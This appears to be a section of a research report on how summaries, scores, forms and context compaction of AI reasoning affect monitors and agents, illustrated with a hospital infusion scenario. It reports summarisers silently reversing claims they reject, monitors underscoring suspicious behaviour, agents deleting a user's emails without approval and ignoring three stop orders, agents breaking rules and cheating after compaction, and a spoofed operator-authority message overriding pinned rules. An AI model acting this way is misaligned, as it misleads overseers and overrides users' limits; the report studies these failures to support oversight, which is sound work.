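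These summaries covered actions rather than reasoning, but the comparison with OwlSight is useful. Removing specifics seems to help a reviewer identify what kind of activity an agent is engaged in, but it hurts when the evidence is a specific detail, such as someone's address or the date on a weight record.

### Summaries that change the meaning

A summary that turns "80 kg, according to a record from two years ago" into "the patient weighs 80 kg" is worse than one that omits the weight, because it presents a doubtful figure as a fact. If the weight were omitted, the pharmacist would at least know it was missing. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found a similar problem in language models' summaries of scientific papers, which often stated results more broadly than the papers did.

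Summarisers may also alter claims that they disagree with. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair were identical except that one made a claim the models would accept and the other made the opposite claim. The researchers asked models to summarise both. They counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer, and calculated

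gap = faithful rate for accepted claims − faithful rate for rejected claims

Since only the claim differs, a gap above zero means that the model's disagreement affected its summary. All the models with safety or preference training had a gap, and across all 22 versions tested the gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, summarising about 99% of accepted claims faithfully but only 66.7% of rejected ones. Larger models within a family tended to have larger gaps. On matters of opinion, where models are less likely to hold a firm belief, almost all summaries were faithful.

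When a model refuses to summarize a document, the reader is inconvenienced but can see the refusal. A summary that reverses the document's claim without warning would leave the reader believing the opposite of what the document said. On safety topics, Claude refused 46.6% of the time and reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, reversed 6.2% of such claims after its first stage of post-training and 46.9% after the next, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

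Zahraei and colleagues tested documents, so their percentages may not carry over to reasoning traces. The danger for a monitor is still clear, because a monitor is often looking for mistaken claims. Suppose the infusion model wrongly reasons that kidney function has no bearing on the second drug. A summariser with better medical knowledge might write that the model "considered the second drug in light of the kidney result". The pharmacist would then miss a mistake that they would have noticed in the trace.

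Better instructions may not be enough to prevent this. Zahraei and colleagues tried prompts meant to make the models report claims faithfully, but these did not solve the problem. Asking the models to reason before summarising widened the gap in several of the larger ones. For Llama-3.1-70B, it rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

### When the answer departs from the trace

Even a perfect summary can mislead if the model's answer doesn't follow from its trace. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested whether answers follow from traces. They edited the end of a trace to favour a different answer, then let the model read the edited trace and write its final response. They added either a bare statement of the new answer or a plausible argument for it.

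They tested six open models on science questions from GPQA Diamond and simpler factual questions from the MMLU test. The table shows how often three of the models gave the answer that the plausible argument supported.

| Model | Science questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| R1-32B | 43% | 90% |
| OR1 (R1-32B after further reinforcement learning) | 28% | 59% |
| QwQ-32B | 21% | 12% |

The models often kept reasoning while writing the final response. On one question about the population of Tunisia, QwQ's edited trace concluded that the answer was 39%. QwQ gave that answer when it had to respond immediately, but when it could explain itself first, it argued that 39% didn't fit the data and chose 24%. Across the science questions, allowing an explanation changed about a third of the answers for four of the six models.

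These figures don't measure how often a model departs from an unedited trace. An edited trace contains a long argument for one answer followed by a conclusion that favours another, and a model that ignores the conclusion may be right to do so. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring it can make answers more accurate, but they worry that a monitor who reads only the trace would expect a different answer from the one the model gives.

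Zahraei and colleagues later described a related pattern in their summarising task, where some models wrote in their reasoning that they would report the document faithfully but then changed its claim in the summary they wrote. A monitor needs the final response as well as the summary of the reasoning, so it can at least check whether the two reach the same conclusion. On the ward, if the summary of the reasoning ends at 4 mg per hour but the order is for 8 mg, the mismatch should prompt a phone call.

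### Isolating the effect of the summary

Few studies directly compare raw reasoning with the summaries that users see. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the displayed summaries, and describes one summary that covered only the format of an answer, not the mathematics behind it. Length and a few striking examples don't show how many problems a monitor would miss. OwlSight's test measures detection on the same traces before and after shortening, but doesn't use a developer's own summaries. METR tested a developer's summaries against raw traces from a different model, so the comparison isn't between two versions of the same reasoning.

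Isolating the summary's effect requires having the same monitor read the same cases twice, once with the full trace and once with the summary. METR had GPT-5's raw traces, so it could have come close to this by running them through a summariser and scoring the monitors again.

Suppose researchers do this for 200 infusion orders that the consultant's remark is known to have changed:

| | Caught with the summary | Missed with the summary |
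|---|---|---|
| **Caught with the full trace** | 85 | 35 |
| **Missed with the full trace** | 5 | 75 |

The monitor catches 120 of the 200 cases with the full traces and 90 with the summaries, so summarising lowers the detection rate by 15 percentage points. The researchers can then look for the remark in the cases that the monitor missed. If it is absent from 28 of the 35 summaries for cases caught only with the full trace, the summariser removed it in those 28, and the monitor overlooked it in the other 7. If 50 of the 75 traces for cases missed both ways never mention the remark, no change to the summariser would help with those 50.

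The monitor would also have to read orders that the remark did not affect, and the researchers should adjust it to the same false positive rate for traces and summaries. Otherwise, a monitor that raised fewer flags on shorter texts would make the summaries look worse than they are. A version with no reasoning would show how much the summary adds to the order. Another version, with whole sentences from the trace cut to the summary's length, would help separate the effect of shortening from that of rewording.

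Outside researchers can already run this experiment on open models, but they would have to supply their own summariser. Only the developers can run it with the summarisers their customers depend on, and they could publish the detection rates without releasing any raw traces.

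## What is lost when the analysis becomes a score, a label or a form?

A written summary can include a doubt that nobody expected, but labels, scores and forms can record only what their designers chose to ask about. A yes-or-no label records the answer to one question, but not the degree. A score adds the degree, but still describes a single quantity. In steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1, it has eleven possible values and can carry up to 3.5 bits. A form with named fields can record answers to several questions, each within the limits of its field.

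### Two patients at 0.3

Suppose the hospital asks the infusion model for a risk score, meaning the probability that the drug will cause a severe reaction. Two patients score 0.3. The first may have an allergy that always leads to a reaction. Nobody has tested for it, and 30% of the ward's patients have it, so the model uses that rate. The second patient has tested negative for the allergy but has a weak heart. Of patients with the same heart readings, 30% have reacted severely, and no further test can predict which patients will.

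In the first case the evidence is weak. In the second it is good, and a severe reaction is simply less likely than not. With invented costs of 100 for a severe reaction, 40 for withholding the drug and 2 for an allergy test, the expected costs are:

| Response | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Give the drug now | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
| Withhold the drug | 40 | 40 |
| Test for the allergy, then decide | 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 14 | 2 + 30 = 32 |

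The ward should test the first patient, but give the second the drug and have staff ready to treat a reaction. A controller that receives only the number 0.3 has to choose the same action for both. Some risk scores multiply probability by severity. On those scores, 0.3 could also mean a near-certain minor reaction.

### Does 0.3 mean 30%?

Both scores may be perfectly accurate. A score is *calibrated* if, among all the cases that receive 0.3, 30% turn out bad, and likewise for every other value. To measure this, researchers sort N cases into groups with similar scores and compare each group's average score with its share of bad cases. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by n_b, the number of cases in group b:

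ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |average score in b − share of bad cases in b|

A model can do well on this measure without telling anyone which cases to worry about. In the month when 100 of 1,000 approvals rested on an unverified claim, a model that gave every approval a score of 0.1 would have been perfectly calibrated. Researchers therefore add two other measures. The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the score and y is 1 for a bad case and 0 for a good one, so lower is better. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Here is the constant score beside the pharmacy's original warning, restated as probabilities:

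| Score | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every approval | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| 0.61 if flagged, 0.034 if not | 0 | 0.056 | 0.83 |

Most tests of language models concern a model's confidence that its own answer is right. Reasoning seems to make that confidence more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Their confidence grew more accurate as the trace went on and they considered alternatives or backtracked.

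Longer reasoning doesn't always improve a model's confidence estimates. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident on questions about climate and health. In one test in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), o3-mini's calibration error rose by 7 percentage points from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest, and Claude's rose by 2. But on the 200 multiple-choice questions in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5's Brier score was worse at low effort (0.141) than at standard (0.117) or high (0.121). Five of the 15 models in that test scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence.

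How closely a single model family's confidence matches its accuracy varies widely by task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked the same model questions about a folder of financial documents. It gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more, and 83% were right. The grading software sometimes rejected correct answers in an unfamiliar format, so the true gap may be smaller. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself an average chance of 62% on 87 open conjectures and solved nine, or 10%.

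The model had chosen those conjectures because it expected to solve them, which probably favoured the ones it had overrated. Its scores were still useful for ranking, since it solved 4 of the 17 problems it scored at 0.75 or higher and 5 of the other 70. A hospital could use such scores to decide which orders to check first, but it shouldn't read them as probabilities until it has compared them with outcomes on its own ward. The suspicion scores a monitor gives another model's behaviour need the same check, because these studies didn't test them.

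Stated confidence also tends to cluster at a few values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from three small open models and found that fewer than 5% came with a stated confidence below 0.5. Wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones.

Reinforcement learning can correct this only in part. One method gives each answer the reward

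R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence earns −0.81, and the same answer with 0.3 earns −0.09. The model has every reason to say 0.3, but it can learn this only from attempts in which it does say 0.3, and it hardly ever makes one. When Wang and colleagues trained a model this way, its calibration error fell but its AUROC didn't rise, because it had only moved between a few favourite values. They got better results on both measures by first training the model on examples whose confidence values covered the whole range.

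### Below the threshold

A controller that must either act or not act needs a threshold. Suppose a monitor gives each infusion order a suspicion score, and the pharmacy can handle 50 false alarms per 1,000 harmless orders. The pharmacy finds the score that only 5% of harmless orders exceed, say 0.35, and has the software flag every order above it. This fixes the false positive rate at 5%, but because the pharmacy set the threshold using only harmless orders, it might catch 90% of harmful orders or 20%.

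The pharmacist then learns nothing about how the remaining orders differ. An order at 0.34 looks the same as one at 0.01. If the scores are calibrated and a missed case costs as much as twenty needless checks, an order is worth checking whenever

20p > 1 − p, or p > 0.048

A threshold of 0.35 therefore discards many orders that the pharmacist would want to see. It reflects how much time the staff have, which may be a good reason to use it, but it isn't evidence that orders scoring below it are safe. Monitors have sometimes described suspicious behaviour in their written reviews and then scored it too low to flag.

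The threshold is even coarser when many scores are identical. If a fifth of harmless orders score exactly 0.3, moving the cut-off from just above 0.3 to just below it raises the false positive rate by 20 percentage points, and no cut-off gives a rate in between.

Scoring cases one at a time can also hide a pattern. Ten orders with a calibrated score of 0.3 each all fall below the threshold, but if the risks are independent, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) that at least one is harmful. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar problem with classifiers that reduce each interaction to a number. If a user asks Claude to click a button on a website, one click isn't enough to tell whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm to defraud advertisers.

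### Reasoning inside a form

A form can affect the analysis if the model has to reason while filling it in. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, using formats such as JSON, which arranges text in named fields that software can read. Stricter formats generally lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, such as school mathematics, but sometimes raised it on classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases. Part of the drop in accuracy came from the order of the fields. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode always put the answer before the reason, so the model answered before doing any reasoning.

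In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected on behalf of .txt, a company that works on structured generation, that the free-text and JSON prompts weren't comparable and that one of the JSON prompts never mentioned JSON or named the fields. With improved prompts, the same small Llama model did slightly better with structure than without it on all three reasoning tasks. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (2024), an independent rerun, found that structure did hurt GPT-4o-mini on some tasks, while results for Gemini 1.5 Flash were less clear.

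Later tests suggest that requiring a format does reduce accuracy for some models, but that the loss is avoidable. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared free text with four formats on science, mathematics and logic problems. All six open models lost accuracy on average. Most of the loss came from asking for the format, and little came from adding software that blocks any token that would break it. Three of the four closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy or improved when they were asked for a format without such software.

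Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, got a very different result for Haiku. Its accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with JSON, while the stronger Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. The difference between the forms probably explains much of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues asked for reasoning and an answer, whereas Fan also asked for the known values, the approach and a verification of every step, and Haiku often ran out of tokens before finishing. The token limit wasn't the only problem, because GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times as many tokens available. Fan argues that a form hurts when the task is already near the limit of what the model can do. That would fit an earlier paper by Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, which found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

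Reasoning first and formatting second avoids most of the harm. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Lee and colleagues found that a separate formatting step significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with open models and worsened it in 2. Letting the model write a reasoning trace before the form improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but worsened it in 11. A form with no room to reason is the riskiest arrangement. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to reply only by filling in the inputs to a program, it skipped the reasoning and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

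A format can also make answers more conventional. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used questions with many good answers, such as "Name a tree", and found that models drifted towards the most common answer when they had to reply in a format like JSON. Only six models shifted significantly when considered individually, but even a small drift is undesirable in a monitor that must notice anything unusual.

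The pump's form has three fields, none of which can record doubt about the patient's weight. The form probably doesn't make the dose much less accurate, because the infusion model finishes its trace before filling it in.

### Four faults in forms

Suppose the infusion model detects signs that the chart belongs to another patient. The pump's form has no field for anything unexpected, so the model must either send a dose or break the format. *Structured outputs create false confidence*, a blog post by the software company BoundaryML, gives the example of a program that must extract receipt details from a picture of an elephant. A free-text field for other concerns would help if someone reads it.

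Many forms also lack a way to answer "unknown". ConfidenceBench accepted only a choice from A to D and a probability. When a model refused to answer, ffrench-Constant and colleagues recorded a random choice at 25% confidence, because leaving out refusals would have inflated the scores of models that refused the hardest questions. Most refusals on questions about the wording of books were on copyright grounds, so a recorded 25% could mean that the model was guessing or that it was unwilling to quote the book.

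When a form requires a field, a model can make up an entry to fill it. When software forced GPT-5.4-nano to reply in XML, a format similar to JSON, the model skipped calculations and filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues report that its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points. The older GPT-5-nano handled the same prompt well, so the fault was specific to one model. That entry is obviously wrong, but if the pump's form required a kidney result and nobody had done the test, a made-up "normal" would be much harder to spot.

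Finally, the sender and the receiver may understand a field differently. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes two quantities that both go by the name of confidence:

before reasoning: P(correct | question)

after answering: P(correct | question, trace, answer)

A model checking a drug dose might reasonably put 0.9 on its arithmetic and 0.6 on the dose being safe. A controller that receives a field called "confidence" can't tell which of these it has. If the model reports the 0.9, a pharmacist may take it as the probability that the dose is safe. The pharmacist would then overestimate the dose's safety, even though the model reported accurately and the pharmacist read the number correctly.

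### The case for structure

These faults are arguments for better forms. In free text, a reader may not notice that the date of the weight is missing. In a form, the blank shows. A revised form for the infusion could look like this, with "unknown" allowed in every field:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dose | 8 mg per hour |
| Weight used | 80 kg |
| Date of that weight | Two years ago |
| Main doubt | The weight may be out of date |
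| What would settle it | Weigh the patient |
| If the weight is wrong | Halve the dose |
| Prohibited until then | Raising the dose |
| Other concerns | Kidney result from this morning rules out the second drug |

Software could hold any order based on a weight more than a month old, or block a dose increase until a new weight is entered. Either rule would be much harder to enforce from a paragraph of prose. Hospitals use fixed handoff formats such as SBAR and I-PASS partly to make clinicians state such details explicitly.

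Explicitly requiring a model to write out its reasoning can also improve that reasoning. When answering in free text, the open model Olmo 3.1 32B guessed on 16% of one set of logic puzzles and showed no working. Lee and colleagues report that a required reasoning field prevented this.

An automatic check can pass a form that contains a wrong answer. In the same study, blocking tokens that would break the format raised the share of valid replies from 56% to 92%, while accuracy fell from 57% to 56%. Sánchez argues that an auditor needs a "receipt" for each claim, meaning a pointer to evidence that a third party can open and check. For the infusion, the receipt would link the 80 kg figure to the old record. Software could confirm that the record exists and contains that figure, but a pharmacist would have to judge whether the figure still applies.

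### Reduction in layers

Anthropic's monitoring of computer use combines free text, fields and labels. A model first reduces each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a structured summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and any real-world effects. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites representative interactions, so a reviewer can open the originals.

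This design addresses two of the losses from scoring. The second step can find a click farm that no single interaction reveals. The model also has instructions to flag clearly harmful use that isn't on its list. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't precisely cover.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of first-step summaries with the originals. Including summaries with minor deficiencies, they rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the second step is harder to assess because its reports contain more abstract inferences.

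The citations help most when the report already looks suspicious. At launch, reviewers read the report first and opened the cited interactions, plus a random sample, only if they agreed that the report suggested a violation. If the first step had dropped the one detail that pointed to a violation, the report would probably have looked harmless and nobody would have opened the original. Random checks of unflagged users could show how often this happens, but Sumers and colleagues note that human review of unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at scale. A hospital auditor, who already has a right to see the records, could check a random sample of unflagged infusion orders every week.

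## What happens when an agent or machine acts on a compressed record?

After compaction, an agent usually keeps acting with only the summary, whereas an auditor who doubts a summary can open the original record if someone has kept it.

### How compaction works

Compaction starts when an agent's working record reaches a set share of the model's length limit, typically 90 to 95% according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. However, *Slipstream* (2026) reports that in practice systems compact well before the record is full, because models make poorer use of a record as it grows. The program running the agent usually asks the model doing the work to write the summary. The program then starts a new record with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and a request to continue.

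After an agent's context is compacted, the summary is the only history available to the agent and to later compactions, as *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) explains. If the first summary omits an instruction, later summaries can't restore it unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it in a file.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting email anyway. Willison (2026) quotes her posts and describes her screenshot of the chat, in which she told the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 while it kept running commands. She had to run to her computer to stop it. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an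 AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that hundreds of emails were lost.

Yue said the same workflow had been working well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction. The OECD entry doesn't mention compaction, and *Lost in Context Compaction* cites the incident as its motivation without confirming the cause. Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting, but it doesn't explain as well why the agent continued after three new orders to stop.

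*Lost in Context Compaction* recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent could list, read and delete emails. The user asked for suggestions and told it not to act without approval. Once the record passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion. The researchers ran 100 sessions, using 20 random seeds and five wordings of that message.

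| Stage | Sessions | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | 100 | 0 |
| After compaction | 100 | 30 |
| – summary kept the instruction | 25 | 2 |
| – summary omitted the instruction | 75 | 28 |
| After compaction, with the user repeating the instruction | 100 | 13 |

The last row is the most useful comparison because those sessions used the same summaries and mailboxes as the 30% row. Repeating the instruction prevented more than half of the violations, so its absence caused many of them, but not the remaining 13. In one published session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent that reads such a summary may take "continue" as approval even if it can see the instruction to wait.

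### How often rules survive

The same researchers then tested *side constraints*, standing instructions that limit how a task may be done, more widely. They wrote 15 on matters such as which actions the agent may take, what it may disclose and how it should reach an answer. They inserted each one into 50 long chats, 50 records of tool use and 50 research sessions, for 750 cases of each kind. One model judged whether the summary still contained the constraint. Another then answered a question with two options, only one of which obeyed the constraint.

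The summaries kept 17% of the constraints on average. GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest summariser tested, kept 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. Summaries of shorter records kept more, up to about 90% for tool-use records of 10,000 tokens. Having the user call the constraint important helped less, raising one summariser's rate from 24% to 38%. The summarisers lost real constraints as well as inserted ones, and none kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints taken from real reports of software problems.

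A model that has never seen a constraint will still choose the compliant option some of the time. The researchers correct for this with a measure called *effective retention*:

ER = (c_after − c_none) / (c_best − c_none)

Here c_after is the compliance rate after compaction, c_none is the rate without the constraint, and c_best is the rate when the constraint appears immediately before the question. In the tool-use sessions, c_after averaged 54% and c_best averaged 98%. If c_none were 50%, effective retention would be 4/48, or about 8%.

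Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents go on to break the rules in their actions. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, followed by harmless work and then a request that would break the rule. Five of the nine tasks involved organisational policies, such as a $100 spending limit or a requirement to write in English, and four involved hard safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, each attempted every task three times. Software checked the resulting tool calls for the forbidden effect.

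With the full record, no model broke a rule in 189 sessions. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions. Models that had never received the rule broke it in 47%, so the compaction undid nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 reached 59%, while GLM-5.1 stayed at zero.

Violations occurred in 38% of the 315 sessions in which the summary omitted the rule and in none of the 90 in which it kept the rule. These counts include sessions in which someone had tampered with the material being summarised. Chen also had three other judge models re-score 81 sessions and took the majority view, which found violations in 40% of the 63 sessions in which the summary omitted the rule and in none of the other 18.

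GLM-5.1's good result came from its summaries. On the organisational policies, it broke the rule 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% of the time with DeepSeek's. A hospital that tests only the model giving the advice could therefore miss problems from the summariser, the component most likely to cause violations. The overall violation rate of 30% also depends on summary length. As Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%.

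Compaction raised violations of organisational policies by 50 percentage points and violations of hard safety norms by 6 points, a ratio of 8.3. Models usually refuse to delete a production database even if nobody has forbidden it, but they have no reason to avoid outside email addresses unless someone tells them to. The exact ratio is uncertain because the per-task figures imply only five violations of safety norms in 84 sessions, and two more would have reduced it to about six. It is still clear that compaction increased violations more for local rules. The infusion model might refuse an obviously lethal dose without any instruction, but the rule against raising this patient's dose before weighing exists only in the record.

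Chen's agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but two of the inbox agents did. The tests used different models and tasks, and the inbox summaries could also misstate the job. Keeping a rule in the record seems necessary for reliable compliance but isn't always enough.

### Why prohibitions go first

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* hypothesizes that summaries lose prohibitions because a model writing a compaction summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without a prohibition, though it may then do so in the wrong way.

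The researchers gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating: no copying the reference program, no internet access and no wrapping of the original. They explicitly told the summariser to keep constraints that should persist, but the first summary still omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. In real coding sessions, 6.2% of feature requests were lost, compared with 36.8% of instructions about what not to do or touch, which is the sixfold difference noted earlier.

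A goal also tends to leave evidence throughout the record. A half-built feature shows up in the files and in each test result, but a prohibition that the agent obeys may appear only in the sentence that first stated it. This would fit a result in *Lost in Context Compaction*, where constraints from real software projects survived more often than inserted ones for most summarisers. In some of the real-project sessions, the agent had restated the constraint as it worked.

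An instruction's position may explain part of the loss. Standing rules often come at the start of a session, and most summarisers in *Lost in Context Compaction* kept late instructions better than early ones. In Chen's tests, where the rule came first, a method that always preserved the oldest turn caused no violations. But position can't explain all of the loss, because instructions about process survived least often even when the researchers inserted every type of constraint at the same point.

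Developers can easily miss these losses if they judge compaction by task performance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on long tasks whether compaction happened early or late. Their goals were fixed, and they could reread their work in files, but not the anti-cheating rules. Missing rules don't explain the cheating in this study, which began before the first compaction. An agent already breaking a rule might also have less reason to restate it in a summary.

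### Keeping rules outside the summary

One remedy is to store side constraints separately from the summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, a small model reads each user message as it arrives and copies any side constraint into a list. After compaction, the program attaches the list to the summary. This kept 90 to 95% of constraints in the three kinds of session and raised compliance from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Rewriting the summariser's prompt to ask for constraints also helped, but summaries of long chats still kept fewer than 40% of them.

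Chen's version, *constraint pinning*, copies each rule word for word into a protected part of the record, restores it after every compaction and checks that it is still there. Violations fell to zero for all seven models, and pinning used about 47 tokens. It didn't make the agents too cautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the record but not pinned.

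A pinned rule can become wrong, though, so someone must be able to change it. If the pharmacist cancels a restriction, the program has to remove it, but it shouldn't do so for just anyone. In a stress test, a message that falsely claimed the operator's authority to replace the pinned rules led to violations in 17% of cases. Labelling the rules as coming from the operator reduced this only to 10%. Chen concludes that real changes need a separate channel that text in the record can't imitate.

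Neither method is designed for conditions that the model works out for itself. On the ward, the infusion model reasoned that the dose should be held until someone had weighed the patient. A program that reads only user messages would miss this condition because no user stated it. The revised form described earlier could help, because it has a field for what is prohibited and until when, and software could pin the contents of that field.

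### Summaries of summaries

Overnight, the infusion agent might compact its record several times, each time summarising the previous summary. Chen found that violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Agents can also lose what they learned on their own, such as a pattern that becomes visible only after several observations.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured this with 56 small games whose rules the players had to discover. In one, the player turns dials and presses buttons to work out what the changing lamps mean. For each game, a designer's note states the rules in at most 300 characters, and an agent that reads it almost always wins. Liu compared two setups. In the first, a single agent made eight attempts and remembered all of them. In the second, eight agents made one attempt each, and each left the next a note of up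 to 300 characters.

All six models learned less in the chain. The chain lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience, and after eight attempts it had reached roughly the level that a single agent reached after two and a half to four. Liu then changed one part of the arrangement at a time. These are the average scores, out of 5, for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where it lost most:

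| What each new attempt starts from | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note based on the full record of earlier attempts | 3.47 |
| The full record, read by a new agent | 4.29 |
| The full history, remembered by the same agent | 4.24 |

The total loss is the difference between the last row and the first, and it splits into three parts:

4.24 − 1.65 = (4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65) = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

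Changing the agent caused no loss. Compressing the record once lowered the score by 0.82 points, and basing each note on the previous one lowered it by another 1.82, or 70% of the total loss. That share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, which also had trouble summarising the full record. These shares may not be typical, because Liu chose the games with the largest losses. Across all 56 games, though, the full record still recovered 0.39 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.64-point loss.

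The notes had enough room for the rules, as the designer's versions show. Asking the agents to list what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open didn't help either. Liu argues that the agents didn't know which observations to keep because they hadn't yet worked out the rules. Suppose the patient's blood pressure dips an hour after each change of the drug bag. If three summaries in a row record "brief dip, recovered" but omit the time, no later reader can find the pattern from them.

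Liu therefore recommends storing the raw record and basing every new summary on it. This is harder outside a small game, because agents compact their records when the records grow too long for the model to read at once. Storage alone may not help. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that saving a full copy where the agent could consult it didn't improve task scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one benchmark. Those agents had to decide to consult the copy, whereas Liu's summariser was given the record.

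Repeated handoffs are much safer when the agents only need to pass on a list of facts. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, had models relay 12 facts through six handoffs, with instructions to repeat everything. A strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in each of five formats. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved between 61% and 82%. For that model, a fixed set of JSON fields lost more facts than most formats at the first step but far fewer over the remaining handoffs, dropping 4.7 percentage points compared with 21.8 for free prose.

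The strong model's result differs sharply from an earlier one that Zeng cites. Ao and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. Zeng attributes the difference to the task, since losses are larger when each stage has to transform the content. Liu's agents had to interpret and compress what they saw, which may be why even strong models lost so much.

Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chain, the wrong name reached the end in 83 to 100% of cases, depending on the format. If the first summary gives the patient's weight as 80 kg without the date, the date will still be missing after five perfect handoffs. Handoffs between clinicians carry a similar risk, but clinicians can ask each other questions.

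### From words to motion

When a machine acts, the last handoff is from language to movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind divides the work. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, takes the user's request, observes the room and plans the steps. A separate action model turns camera images and a short instruction into motor commands. An earlier generation had the same division (*Gemini Robotics 1.5*, 2025). *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a newer action model in November.

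Suppose someone asks a robot to put a watering can in a bin on the bottom shelf. The reasoning model might first call the action model as a tool, with an instruction to pick up the can. It then watches the video to judge whether the step is complete, and either starts the next step or tries again. A reason or prohibition reaches the action model only if the reasoning model includes it in the call. Google therefore tests whether the reasoning model itself refuses unsafe calls and stops the robot when a person comes close.

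The information that comes back is also imperfect. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model was right 57.4% of the time when identifying which fifth of a task a video frame belonged to. It found the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy. Neither of Google's July announcements gives a figure for how often the robot's movement matches the stated plan.

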